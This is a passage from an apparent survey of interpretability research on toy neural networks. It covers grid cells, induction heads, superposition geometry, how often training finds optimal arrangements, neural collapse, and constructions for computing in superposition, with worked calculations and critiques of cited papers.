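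This does more to answer the charge that grids appear haphazardly than to support the claim about path integration. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, pointed out that the theory concerns the waves in the targets. The same targets can produce grids in networks that receive no velocity signal and so can't do path integration. They also disputed the robustness of the grids, because the reply had varied the target's width only from 11 to 13 cm, while their own earlier search had covered 8 to 20 cm. When they repeated the wider search with networks as large as those in the reply, the grids were still highly sensitive to the width.

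The dispute is about the 0.6 in the calculation above. If researchers who already know about grid cells adjust the targets until grids appear, they will probably succeed whether or not path integration explains the brain's grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues think it highly unlikely that these networks would have predicted grid cells if nobody had already known that grid cells existed. That seems right, given the results from the 11,000 networks.

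But path integration may still be part of the explanation. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, review the later work and argue that path integration explains why the lattices within a module line up. Models that only optimise how well the cells encode position can produce hexagonal lattices, but in two groups rotated 30 degrees from each other, which researchers don't find in animals. Adding path integration to these models aligns the lattices.

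Dorrell and Whittington then optimised a code for position in four ways, with or without path integration and with two different objectives. The linear objective keeps rewarding the code for separating positions that are already easy to tell apart, and the nonlinear one stops doing so. With few neurons, they found:

| | Linear objective | Nonlinear objective |
|---|---|---|
| **No path integration** | Place cells | Place cells with several fields each |
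| **Path integration** | One grid module | Several grid modules |

With more neurons than positions, all four versions gave ordinary place cells. These results are much better evidence than a single network with grids, because they show what each assumption contributes and when grids fail to appear. They support a weaker version of the original claim, in which path integration produces grids only when combined with a suitable objective and limits on the neurons.

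Even a network with the right lattices may not use them as the brain does. Dorrell and Whittington report that in standard trained recurrent networks, the units that track position respond to parallel bands across the floor, and the networks can do path integration without their grid cells. Connections measured in the brain instead fit a mechanism in which grid cells perform path integration.

One reviewer of the 2026 paper objected that modellers who tune parameters while looking for a function are strongly biased towards finding what they want. Dorrell and Whittington answered that a theory that works only for specific parameter values can still be useful, since the brain might have those values. But they agreed to tone down their account of the experimental evidence linking grid cells to path integration.

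A good statistical match with the brain was not conclusive either. One group had found that path-integrating networks predicted recordings from mice nearly as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that the match came partly from the method, which fits a weighted sum of the network's units to each recording. Networks whose activity varies in more independent ways give the method more distinct signals to combine, which can improve the fit. The researchers found that such networks did score higher across the architectures they compared, but cautioned that this correlation was not yet strong evidence.

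### Induction heads

Researchers have followed one mechanism, the induction head, from toy language models to large ones. An attention head is a part of a transformer that moves information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and reaches "Ada" again, the head raises the probability of "Lovelace".

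Researchers first worked out how induction heads operate in very small transformers made only of attention layers. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson and colleagues then asked whether these heads explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use information from earlier in its input. They called their evidence strong and causal for small attention-only models, because removing the heads had damaged this ability. They called it correlational for large models, because it relied on observations such as the heads and the ability appearing at the same time in training.

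The existence of induction heads in larger models has held up well. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, cites evidence that they appear in models of various sizes, at similar points in training and similar relative depths. Their role in learning from examples in the prompt is more doubtful, and this was the claim for which Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence. Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt (2025) removed heads from language models and found that learning from a few examples in the prompt depended mostly on a different kind, function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. Function-vector heads carry information about which task the examples demonstrate, and many had been induction heads earlier in training.

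Trott separates five ways a mechanism might be the same in two models: its function, when it develops, its position, its relations to other parts, and its geometry. To test two of them, Trott studied heads that attend to the immediately preceding word or word fragment, using nine seeds of each of four Pythia language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. The heads usually appeared after about 1,000 training steps, and a single curve accounted for 95% of the variation in their development across all the models. Their positions varied considerably more. Trott didn't test geometry, and we can't conclude that two networks' feature directions form the same shapes just because both networks contain heads with the same function.

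### Arguments for and against toy models

Sorscher and colleagues defend training small networks as "a more unbiased search over the space of circuit solutions" than imagination alone might allow. The grid-cell dispute shows how the choice of targets can reintroduce bias. Modular addition supports their argument better. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* recounts how a small transformer learned a wave-based solution that researchers understood only afterward, so they can't have chosen the settings to produce it.

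Toy models are also simple enough to understand. Reutlinger and colleagues contrast Schelling's model with a far more realistic one of youth unemployment in Stockholm, which has 87,924 agents based on demographic data. They doubt that researchers can grasp a model that complex. A toy network as complicated as a language model would help just as little, since we already have the language model.

Sceptics reply that toy models are simple because they leave out things that matter. *Is credibility a guide to possibility?* makes this point about toy models of markets and populations, which exclude factors known to influence the real ones. One remedy is to add the missing factors gradually. Reutlinger and colleagues describe a model of incomes in which agents exchange money much as colliding gas molecules exchange energy. A later version let agents save part of their money and matched real income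 data more accurately. But researchers need measurements from the real system, as they had here, to tell whether making a model more complicated has made it more accurate.

Schaeffer and colleagues raise the deeper objection that tasks and solutions don't correspond one to one. Several objectives can have the same best solution, so finding grid cells in both a network and a brain doesn't prove that they are solving the same problem. One objective can also have several good solutions, so we can't tell from the problem alone which one a system will use. We know a language model's training objective because people choose it, so the first difficulty is less serious for language models than for brains, but the second still applies in full.

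Schaeffer and colleagues expect some findings to carry over from one system to another. Any system that finds ripe apples in colour photographs will need some representation of round red objects, so if one model has such a representation, we can reasonably predict that other systems doing this task will too. But a system can spread that representation over a large number of neurons in many ways, and the way it does so depends on details that differ between systems. By the same reasoning, toy models should be a better guide to which properties a large network represents than to the exact angles between the directions that represent them.

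## If an arrangement is optimal, does training find it?

Two runs of the same toy model that differ only in their random starting weights can end with different angles between feature directions. A calculation can show which arrangement of these directions has the lowest loss, but training only makes repeated small changes to the weights that lower the loss, until no small change lowers it further.

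A set of weights is a local minimum if every small change to it raises the loss. The global minimum, or optimum, is the one with the lowest loss. Each minimum has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training reaches it. How often training finds the optimum depends on the size of its basin, which we can't work out from the loss at the optimum alone.

### Why half the runs can fail

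We can work out the basins by hand for the toy model with two equally important features, one dimension and no bias. When p = 0.1, the opposite pair (1, −1) has a loss of 0.003, compared with 0.031 for the aligned pair (0.71, 0.71).

Suppose a run starts with two small positive weights. All its readings are then positive or zero, so the ReLU has no effect and the network behaves like a linear model, for which the aligned pair is best. To reach the opposite pair, one weight would have to become negative, but training increases a positive weight when it gets close to zero. If the second weight is slightly positive, for example, the network predicts a value slightly above zero for the second feature whenever the first is active. This is slightly better than predicting zero, because the second feature is sometimes active too and is never negative.

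If training follows the exact gradient in tiny steps, every run that starts with two small weights of the same sign ends at the aligned pair. Random weights have the same sign half the time, so about half of all runs finish with roughly ten times the lowest possible loss. With rarer features (p = 0.01), about half the runs still fail, and their loss is about a hundred times the minimum.

Real training is noisier than this because each step uses a random batch of inputs. A run can escape the aligned pair by passing through (1, 0), where the loss is 0.033, slightly above the aligned pair's 0.031. Noise could push some runs over this low barrier, so the share of runs that fail will depend on the batch size and the learning rate (the size of each step).

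McGrath's exact solution of this case, published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, also has two minima for some combinations of sparsity and importance. McGrath noted that the global minimum can have a considerably smaller basin than the local ones, for example near a phase change.

### Choosing the best run

To get around this problem, Elhage and colleagues fitted each model several times in the experiments that distorted the pentagon and kept the solution with the lowest loss. They found two-dimensional activation vectors much harder to optimise than three-dimensional ones. One plausible reason is that an extra dimension lets a direction rotate around an obstacle it would otherwise have to cross. For the networks with ten features and five neurons, they trained 1,000 models at each sparsity level and showed the best, though they say typical solutions were often similar.

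Picking the best of many runs is a sensible way to find the best arrangement. The rejected runs were also useful because they showed how the loss of each shape changed with sparsity and where the pentagon stopped being the best. But we learn little from this method about what a single run will produce. If a share s of runs reaches the best arrangement, the best of N runs will show it with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. With s = 0.01 and N = 1,000, that is over 99.99%. A picture of the best run would look the same whether 1% or 100% of runs had reached the arrangement.

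*Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands* (Sharma, Proca and colleagues, 2026) counted how many training runs found the optimal arrangement. The recurrent networks were trained to receive one number at each step and output the number received k steps earlier. In most of these experiments, the activation vector had only two dimensions but had to hold every number the network had yet to output. The direction that represents an input changes as the input gets older, so the network needs a direction for each age.

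With a ReLU on the output, an input causes no interference if its direction points away from the readout. The best arrangement for sparse inputs therefore keeps the waiting inputs in the half of the plane facing away from the readout, and only the input due to be read out in the other half. The networks with the lowest loss matched this arrangement closely when their memory also had a ReLU, and roughly when it was linear.

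Most of the paper's pictures show the best of 100 runs, and its graph of how the geometry changes with sparsity averages the best 50 of 1,000. For the count, the researchers trained 1,000 networks of each type at each of twelve combinations of delay and sparsity and checked each one for signs of the expected shape.

| Network | Sign of the expected shape | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear memory, linear output | Directions shrink moderately at each step and turn less than 180 degrees before the input is due | 11% to 31% |
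| Linear memory, ReLU output | Directions shrink moderately at each step and turn more than 180 degrees | 21% to 54% |
| ReLU memory, ReLU output | Only the due input points clearly towards the readout | 8% to 31% |

These criteria are loose and don't include the loss, so the true shares could be somewhat higher or lower, but in nearly every setting most runs did not end in the shape shown in the pictures. In the fully linear networks, the share fell as the delay grew. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the task becoming too hard for such a simple network, which often settled for an oscillating solution that was better than nothing.

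They also found a likely cause for some of the failures. Among 1,000 larger networks, with 100 dimensions and 75 features, some ended up with the due inputs pointing away from the readout. The researchers suspect that the ReLU turned these readings into zero and so blocked the signal that would have corrected them, as the threshold for spades did in the playing-card example. None of the networks failed this way with a leaky ReLU, which lets a small fraction of a negative value through. So training could find the better arrangement after a small change to the activation function.

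### What a calculated optimum can tell us

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* found that in a network that sums squares, having features share a dimension lowers the loss only if their kurtosis is above 3.

A network receives two independent features, x₁ and x₂, spread symmetrically around zero and scaled so that their squares average 1. Their kurtosis κ is then the average of their fourth power. The network should output x₁² + x₂², but it has only one neuron, which computes (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)², plus a constant to correct the average. If it uses only the first feature, its loss is the variance of the missing x₂², which is κ − 1. If it weights both features equally, its output includes an unwanted x₁x₂ term, and its lowest possible loss is 4(κ − 1)/(κ + 1). This is smaller than κ − 1 exactly when κ is above 3.

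For features that are active on a fifth of inputs, with values spread evenly when active, κ is 9. Keeping one feature then gives a loss of 8, and sharing gives 3.2. Because the features take rare, large values, missing a square adds a lot to the loss, while the unwanted term matters only when both features are active at once.

When features differ in importance, the calculation also gives the order in which they get space. As Shi and colleagues summarise it, if the kurtosis is above 3, the most important features each get a whole dimension, those in a middle band of importance get part of one, and the least important get none. If the kurtosis is below 3, there is no middle band.

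These results don't show how often training reaches the best division. In our two-feature case, we can work that out from the rest of the loss surface. When κ is above 3, keeping one feature isn't a local minimum, because adding a little weight of either sign on the other feature lowers the loss, so almost every starting point leads to one of the equally good sharing solutions. The ReLU network with two features and one dimension also does best by sharing when features are sparse, but about half its runs get stuck at a worse solution. Two toy models can therefore have similar optima but differ greatly in how often training reaches them.

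### Which polygons are favoured

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) looks beyond the single best solution and considers how much of the parameter space near each candidate has almost the same loss. It studies the ReLU toy model with two-dimensional activation vectors and finds that regular polygons are critical points, where the loss is flat to a first approximation. A critical point can be a minimum or a saddle that training eventually leaves.

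They compared gradient descent with Bayesian learning, which doesn't choose one set of weights. It gives every possible set a probability, based on how well it fits the data and how probable it was beforehand. The resulting distribution is the posterior. The total probability near a critical point is roughly e^(−F), where

F ≈ nL + λ log n.

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the loss per example and λ is the local learning coefficient. This coefficient is low if a large volume of nearby weights gives almost as low a loss, so it works as a measure of complexity.

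The balance between the two terms depends on the number of examples. Suppose, for illustration, that polygon A has L = 0.06 and λ = 6, and polygon B has L = 0.05 and λ = 8. With 500 examples, F is about 67 for A and 75 for B, so the posterior puts far more weight on A even though its loss is higher. With 5,000 examples, F is about 351 for A and 318 for B, so the posterior puts more weight on B. The switch from A to B happens at about 1,460 examples.

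Chen and colleagues found that the same polygons influence gradient descent. The loss stays flat for a while at a level that matches a particular polygon, then drops to the next such level. Both kinds of learning move from solutions with high loss and low complexity to solutions with lower loss and higher complexity.

Despite this similarity, the posterior can shift its probability to any region, however distant, as the number of examples grows, whereas gradient descent has to get there during training by passing through the weights in between. A run can therefore stay at a polygon with very little posterior probability, and a polygon with high posterior probability can be hard to reach. We still have to count runs to learn how often training ends at each polygon.

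### Why tight frames appear

Ivanov and colleagues offer a different explanation for the regular shapes in trained toy models. Their argument has three steps, each with different support.

They *observed* that the features' dimensionalities add up to nearly m, and *proved* that tight frames follow if the total is exactly m. Each feature's dimensionality has an upper limit, and these limits add up to m, so the total can equal m only if every feature reaches its limit. A feature reaches its limit only when the matrix WWᵀ stretches its direction without turning it. Features stretched by the same amount form a group, and different groups are perpendicular. The researchers also *hypothesised* that gradient descent keeps these arrangements stable once formed.

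The proof doesn't explain why training uses the whole budget, or link doing so to a low loss. With two features and one dimension, the opposite pair and the aligned pair both give each feature a dimensionality of 1/2, for a total of 1, so the theory fits the failed runs as well as the successful ones. A network that gives m features a dimension each and drops the rest also uses the whole budget, no matter how many sparse features it could have stored.

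The 3,200 training runs cover 1,600 combinations of width and sparsity, with two seeds each. This is good evidence that the total stays close to m across many conditions, but two seeds are too few to measure how often training under the same conditions produces different shapes.

### Sharing neurons without needing to

Training can also produce structure that the optimum doesn't require. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single neuron can come to represent several features even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity.

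In their main example, a ReLU network has to reproduce inputs in which exactly one feature is active. The loss includes an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights. It goes wrong as follows:

1. Each feature starts with small random weights to all the neurons. By chance, one of these weights is the largest.
2. The pressure to reproduce the feature makes all its weights grow in proportion to their size. The L1 penalty shrinks them all by the same amount. Large weights therefore gain on small ones, and the small ones fall to zero.
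3. In the end each feature depends on a single neuron, usually the one that had the largest weight at the start.
4. Some features pick the same neuron. If their weights have the same sign, they interfere, and training tends to separate them. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU removes the interference, and nothing pushes the features apart.

With 100 features and 100 neurons, there are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 100 chance of being assigned to the same neuron. We therefore expect about 50 collisions, of which about 25 have opposite signs and persist. Doubling the number of neurons only halves the number of collisions, so collisions become rare only when a layer has far more neurons than features.

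Sharing neurons doesn't increase the loss here, because two features are never active at once. A network with one feature per neuron has the same loss, so the starting weights determine which of the two solutions training finds. This fits the result of Jermyn, Hubinger and Schiefer, who got one feature per neuron in a different toy network by changing its starting weights and training method. If features could be active together, sharing neurons would increase the loss, but training might still get stuck in a solution that shares them.

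Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons' activity can produce the same effect as the L1 penalty, so the explanation doesn't depend on that penalty. No one yet knows how much of the sharing in large networks arises this way.

### Neural collapse

In the example of incidental polysemanticity, training finds a structure as good as the alternative, but with neural collapse it can find a regular structure that is worse than a known alternative.

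Neural collapse occurs late in the training of classifiers, such as networks that sort images into ten classes. In the last layer, the activation vectors for all images of one class converge on their mean. These class means spread out evenly, in some versions at right angles to each other. Researchers have also found this collapse in earlier layers, where they call it deep neural collapse.

To explain collapse, theorists use a simplified model that lets the activation vectors entering the last few layers take any value, because the rest of a large network is flexible enough to produce almost any vectors. Earlier work had proved that collapse is optimal in versions of this model with one or two layers, or with only two classes. This suggested that training finds collapse because it is optimal.

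In *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) proved that this explanation fails for deeper models with more classes. They constructed a solution with a lower loss than deep neural collapse for three layers and at least ten classes, and for four or more layers and at least six classes. In their experiments, collapse already stopped being optimal at seven classes with three layers and at three classes with four layers.

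The reason is weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights. If we ignore the ReLUs, the penalty for building a signal of strength s from L layers is smallest when each layer contributes a factor of s^(1/L), which gives a total of L·s^(2/L). With L = 2, the penalty is 2s per signal, so it totals 20 for ten signals of strength 1 and 40 for five signals of strength 4. With L = 10, the totals are 100 and about 66. In a deep network, the penalty depends mostly on how many independent directions the layers use, and much less on how strong the signals are.

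Neural collapse with perpendicular class means needs as many directions as there are classes, but the construction by Súkeník and colleagues needs far fewer. For example, we can name ten classes after the ten pairs of letters from A to E. A middle layer then needs only five directions, one for each letter. Class AB is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and class AC is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0), which are 60 degrees apart, while AB and CD are perpendicular.

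The last hidden layer expands the five directions back to ten, with one reading for each pair of letters. Each reading gives its own two letters a weight of −1 and the other three a weight of +1. In the AB reading, class AB scores −2, classes that share one letter with it score 0, and CD, CE and DE score 2, so only those three are positive after the ReLU. Each class has its own pattern across the ten readings, and the patterns are independent enough for the final weights to identify every class.

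The letter-pair solution's advantage over neural collapse grows with the number of classes when the model has more than three layers. With seven layers, the ratio of its loss to that of neural collapse shrinks at least as fast as one over the fourth root of the number of classes. The proof shows that collapse isn't optimal, but it leaves open whether the letter-pair solution is. It's still optimal for all examples of a class to share a single activation vector in the last layer, which is one part of neural collapse.

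Súkeník and colleagues then trained the simplified model, as well as networks on handwritten digits and small photographs. Gradient descent often found solutions with few directions, some with the symmetry of the letter-pair construction. Strong weight decay, a high learning rate and narrow layers favoured such solutions. With weak weight decay, a low learning rate or wide layers, training found solutions with more directions and often ended in deep neural collapse, even when collapse wasn't the global optimum. They conclude that when training finds collapse, "it is not because of its global optimality" but because of a bias in the optimisation.

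Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, extended the result to cross-entropy, a standard loss for classifiers. They also suggest that training often reaches collapse anyway because, in their analysis, it is more prevalent on the loss surface than other critical configurations. That seems a better explanation than optimality, though a few large basins of attraction could still attract more runs than many small ones.

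Neural collapse shows that a structure's optimality in a toy model may not explain why the structure appears in real networks. Researchers observed a regular structure in real networks and proved that it was optimal in a simplified model, which seemed to explain it completely. With more layers in the model, the structure was no longer optimal, but it still appeared in training.

### Same output, different insides

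The search method can affect a network's internal representation even when the output is the same. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes the position of a point and outputs its colour. Each neuron's activity across all positions is therefore also a picture, which makes the whole computation visible.

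Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose images they liked and an evolutionary algorithm produced variations of them. Kumar and colleagues then trained other networks by gradient descent to draw the same images. In the evolved network for a skull, neurons corresponded to recognisable parts and symmetries, and changing a single weight could open or close the mouth. In the trained network, the patterns neurons produced were much messier, and changing a weight usually distorted the skull in ways that made little sense. The researchers call this messy organisation a fractured entangled representation, and suspect that large models have it too.

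The comparison shows clearly that a network's output doesn't determine its internal organisation. It's much weaker evidence that gradient descent caused the difference in organisation, because several other things differed too. The evolved networks began small and gained parts over time, while the trained ones had a fixed structure. Picbreeder's visitors had no fixed target, while gradient descent optimised towards a finished image.

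Selection is another problem. Visitors continued from images that led to interesting variations, which may have favoured networks whose weights control meaningful parts. The researchers also studied only a few successful images of a very large number. A fairer comparison would train many networks by gradient descent and pick the ones that are easiest to vary.

It's also doubtful how far the result applies to language models. A network that draws one skull gains nothing from being able to draw another, whereas a language model must handle a huge variety of texts with the same weights, so it benefits more from reusing parts. Kumar and colleagues may still be right about large models, but a few small networks that each draw one picture aren't enough evidence to tell.

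### What to report

A claim that training finds a structure should come with the number of seeds and the share of runs that reached it, judged by a criterion chosen before looking at the results. A small number of runs leaves the true success rate very uncertain. If all of ten runs succeed, the true rate could still be as low as 74% at the 95% confidence level, and if none succeed, it could be as high as 26%.

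If researchers show only selected runs, they should give the selection rule and describe the runs they left out. A structure found in the 5% of runs with the lowest loss may be the optimum, but one found in the 5% that look tidiest may be neither optimal nor typical. Plotting each run's loss against the arrangement it learned helps separate runs that reached a different but equally good solution from runs that got stuck.

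The optimiser, learning rate, batch size, length of training and any penalties on weights or activity also belong in the report. In the experiments on neural collapse, changing the learning rate or the weight decay changed the geometry. The loss function can matter as much, since small networks can reach a different solution when they minimise the fourth power of the error instead of its square. Researchers can vary these settings to find out whether a structure comes from the task or from the way they trained the network.

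## Networks can be built to compute in superposition. Does training build them?

A neural network stores features and also computes new ones from them, such as "in French and about cooking", which requires nonlinear functions such as the ReLU. A network computes in superposition if it evaluates more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, by sharing each neuron among several functions. Researchers have constructed weights that do this and proved that they work. It has been harder to establish whether training produces such weights, and one trained network that seemed to compute in superposition turned out to be doing something else.

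Elhage and colleagues trained an early example in 2022. Their network had 40 neurons and had to output the absolute values of 100 features, each between −1 and 1. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), each feature needs two neurons if features don't share them, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features that way. When the features were sparse, the trained network shared its neurons among them.

Shi and colleagues describe how one of these shared circuits handles interference. Suppose a neuron that helps compute |x₁| also raises the output for |x₂| by 0.3. A second neuron, active on the same inputs, lowers that output by 0.5. The sum is −0.2, which a ReLU on the output sets to zero.

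### Wiring a layer by hand

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a task with many more outputs. The inputs are m features, each 0 or 1, with only a few active at once. The layer has to make the AND of every pair of features readable, which is 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise. A single neuron can compute one AND, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 only if both inputs are 1. But with 1,000 features, using one neuron per pair would take 499,500 neurons.

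Each neuron takes a random subset of the features as input, with a weight of 1 for each and a bias of −1. Its activity is zero unless at least two of those features are active. The readout for a pair of features is the average activity of all the neurons that take both as input.

Suppose there are 20,000 neurons, and each has a 5% chance of reading any given feature. About 50 neurons (20,000 × 0.05²) then read both French and cooking. If only French and cooking are active, all 50 output 1, so their average is 1. If only French and dogs are active, the only neurons among the 50 that output 1 are those that also read dogs. These are about 5% of the 50, so the average is about 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 easily separates the two cases, so 20,000 neurons can replace 499,500.

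The scheme depends on sparsity. If French and ten other features are active but cooking is not, the false reading for "French and cooking" is already about 0.5.

Hänni and colleagues prove that every reading can be within a small error ε of the right answer, for every input with few enough active features. This is stronger than requiring only that some threshold separate the readings for "present" from those for "absent". Under that weaker condition, the two kinds of reading could be so close together that the next layer couldn't compute an AND from them.

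The input features may also be in superposition. In that case, the layer first estimates each feature's value with a dot product, then passes these estimates to the same neurons.

Small errors can grow exponentially in a deep network because each layer works on the errors of the one before. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate computing layers with error-correcting ones. Because every feature should be exactly 0 or 1, a correcting layer can push readings close to 0 towards 0 and readings close to 1 towards 1. A network built this way can carry out a long sequence of logical steps on all but a negligible fraction of the permitted inputs. This wouldn't work for a feature that can take any value, since a reading of 0.9 might then be correct. The idea that real networks correct errors can still be tested, and *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites evidence of feature-specific error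 correction in large language models.

### How many neurons does it take?

Summaries of this work give different figures for the required network width, partly because the paper itself gives several. Its abstract gives about m^(2/3) neurons for the all-pairs task, even with inputs in superposition. The theorem for that case lowers this to about √m, and a power of log m is enough if each feature has its own input. The theorem on deep networks also gives m^(2/3), because the error-correcting layers need that width.

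Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, studied networks that compute a given list of m′ ANDs. They mostly assign a random set of neurons to each output, whereas Hänni and colleagues assign one to each input. Both inputs of an AND feed into that output's neurons. A bias of −1 and a ReLU keep only the neurons that received both inputs active, and the next weights average over the set. This works well for inputs that take part in few ANDs. For inputs that take part in many, they use a shared code for the inputs instead. The construction needs about √m′ log m′ neurons when at most two inputs are active.

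They also prove a lower limit on the number of weights by counting. A list of a million ANDs can be ordered in 1,000,000 factorial ways, and the weights need about 18.5 million bits to encode which order the network computes. At 8 bits per weight, the network needs at least 2.3 million weights, which is a square table with about 1,520 neurons on each side. For m′ ANDs, the number of weights must grow at least as fast as m′ log m′. This growth rate still holds if the network is allowed to be wrong on a fixed share, below half, of the relevant inputs.

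A layer of n neurons can therefore compute at most about n²/log n features in this sense, although it can represent exponentially many, so the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space is a poor guide to how many features a layer can compute.

Shi and colleagues explain that this limit is for an architecture that can compute *any* list of pairs, depending on its weights. It therefore doesn't rule out the network of Hänni and colleagues, which has √m neurons, even though the roughly m²/2 pairs of its m features would seem to require more than m/2. That network computes only one list, "every pair, in the usual order", which a few bits are enough to specify.

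| Task | Neurons, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|
| Represent m′ features without computing anything | log m′ |
| All pairs of m features, each with its own input (Hänni and colleagues) | log⁸m / ε² |
| All pairs of m features, inputs in superposition (Hänni and colleagues) | √m / ε², times a power of log m |
| Deep network with m features per step, at most s active (Hänni and colleagues) | m^(2/3) s², times a power of log m |
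| Any list of m′ ANDs, at most two inputs active (Adler and Shavit) | √m′ log m′ is enough, and √(m′ log m′) is the minimum |

These formulas describe how the width grows when m is very large. In networks that people could build, the logarithmic factors can add more neurons than sharing saves. Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸m is about 25 billion for a million features. For 1,000 features it is about 97 million, almost 200 times the number needed with one neuron per pair. The proof uses this width to guarantee that the random subsets work for every pair. The 20,000 neurons in the example above give good readings for typical pairs, but they don't guarantee good readings for all of them.

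The reduction in neurons also depends on how many features are active. For a million ANDs, √m′ log m′ is about 20,000, so Adler and Shavit's construction needs about fifty times fewer neurons than one per AND, if we ignore constants. But Shi and colleagues report that the required network size grows roughly as k × 2^k, where k is the number of active inputs. This factor is 8 for two active inputs and 896 for seven, which would be enough to cancel the reduction.

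*Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives sharper formulas for a narrower question: how many dimensions the activation vector needs if every AND has its own threshold unit and the features have random directions. With k of m features active and the best choice of threshold, about 2k log m dimensions are enough to get every output right on almost every input. Driving the *expected number* of errors to zero takes about 4k log m. The second requirement is stricter because the ANDs share features, so errors come in clusters. For example, a layer that makes no errors on 99.9% of inputs but 10,000 on each of the rest averages ten errors per input.

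These simple formulas also assume that log k is negligible next to log m. For ten active features out of a million, 2k log m is 276, but the fuller formula it approximates, k(3√(2 log k) + √(2 log(m − k)))², gives about 1,370.

### A hundred ReLUs from fifty neurons

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. It seemed to be a clean example of computation in superposition.

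The naive solution computes 50 of these functions perfectly and outputs zero for the others. An active feature has a random value between −1 and 1, for which ReLU(x)² averages 1/6. Dropping half the features therefore gives an average loss of 1/12, or 0.0833, per active feature. The trained network had a lower loss, so it appeared to compute more than 50 functions.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the architecture. The network first writes the features x into a vector of 1,000 numbers, W_E x, in which each feature has a random direction. The neurons read this vector and add their results to it, while the original vector also passes straight through. This direct path is a residual connection. Finally, the network reads out each feature along its own direction. If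 N(x) is what the neurons contribute, the output is

W_EᵀW_E x + N(x),

and the target is x + ReLU(x).

With exactly perpendicular directions, W_EᵀW_E x would equal x, and the neurons would only have to supply ReLU(x). But random directions overlap slightly, so W_EᵀW_E x = x − Mx, where M is a table of these overlaps with their signs reversed. Setting the output equal to the target gives

x − Mx + N(x) = x + ReLU(x), and therefore N(x) = ReLU(x) + Mx.

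The neurons therefore had a different task from the intended one. The target for each feature also included every other feature, typically scaled by about 0.03, because that is the usual overlap between random directions in 1,000 dimensions.

Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain one-layer network on ReLU(x) + Mx and reproduced the original results. When they removed the mixing term Mx by setting M to zero, the network no longer beat the naive loss on sparse inputs. To test whether the mixing term had only helped training find a good solution, they took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without. Its loss went straight back to the naive level. When they varied the amount of random mixing, the loss fell as the entries of M grew to about 0.03, then rose.

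This is strong evidence that the advantage came from the mixing term, although Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single runs. The full mechanism is less certain. Bhagat and colleagues built a solution by hand from M alone. It beat the naive loss but didn't match the trained network.

### Why squared error favours the naive solution

For very sparse features on the clean task (M = 0), no solution is better than the one training finds. When only one feature is active, with value 1, the correct output is one of 100 perpendicular unit vectors. The network's output is a weighted sum of 50 neurons, so it always lies in a space of at most 50 dimensions. The squared lengths of the 100 vectors' projections onto that space add up to at most 50, so the total squared error over the 100 features is at least 50, whatever the weights.

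The naive solution has exactly this error. A solution that shares neurons can spread the error over all the features, but it can't reduce the total. The bound is no longer exact when several features are active at once. Bhagat and colleagues found that networks trained on dense inputs get below 0.0833 by adding a nearly constant value to the outputs of the features they drop.

Adding the mixing term Mx to the target removes the bound, because the 100 target directions are no longer perpendicular and equally long, so a well-chosen 50-dimensional space can capture more of them. This fits Bhagat and colleagues' other finding that the neurons worked mostly within the 50 combinations of inputs that x + Mx amplifies most.

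The bound also doesn't apply to the absolute-value network or the original toy model of superposition. Both have a ReLU on the output, which can remove interference after the neurons' contributions are added up. This helps explain why those networks shared dimensions or neurons under squared error, while the 50-neuron network didn't.

### Changing the exponent

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, so the target was exactly ReLU(x). Training with squared error still gave the naive solution. They minimised the fourth power of the error instead.

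To see why this could matter, suppose a network can either get one feature right and miss another by 1, or miss both by 0.8. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 1.28 in the second, so dropping a feature is better. With fourth powers, the totals are 1 and 0.82, so handling both features imperfectly is better.

The standard deviation of the features' errors divided by their mean measures how evenly a network spreads its errors. This ratio is 0 if all the errors are equal, and 1 if half the features have no error and the rest have equal errors. Training on squared error gave a ratio of 0.999, while raising the exponent from 2 to 2.5, 3, 4, 6 or 8 gave ratios between 0.028 and 0.046. The ratio varied by at most 0.003 across seeds, so this model seems to reach the same kind of solution every time, unlike the toy models that get stuck in different basins.

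In the network trained with fourth powers, each feature strongly activates a set of 5 to 7 neurons, called its codeword, and has slightly negative weights to the other neurons. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The output weights are close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, which is the closest approximation to an inverse when there are fewer neurons than features.

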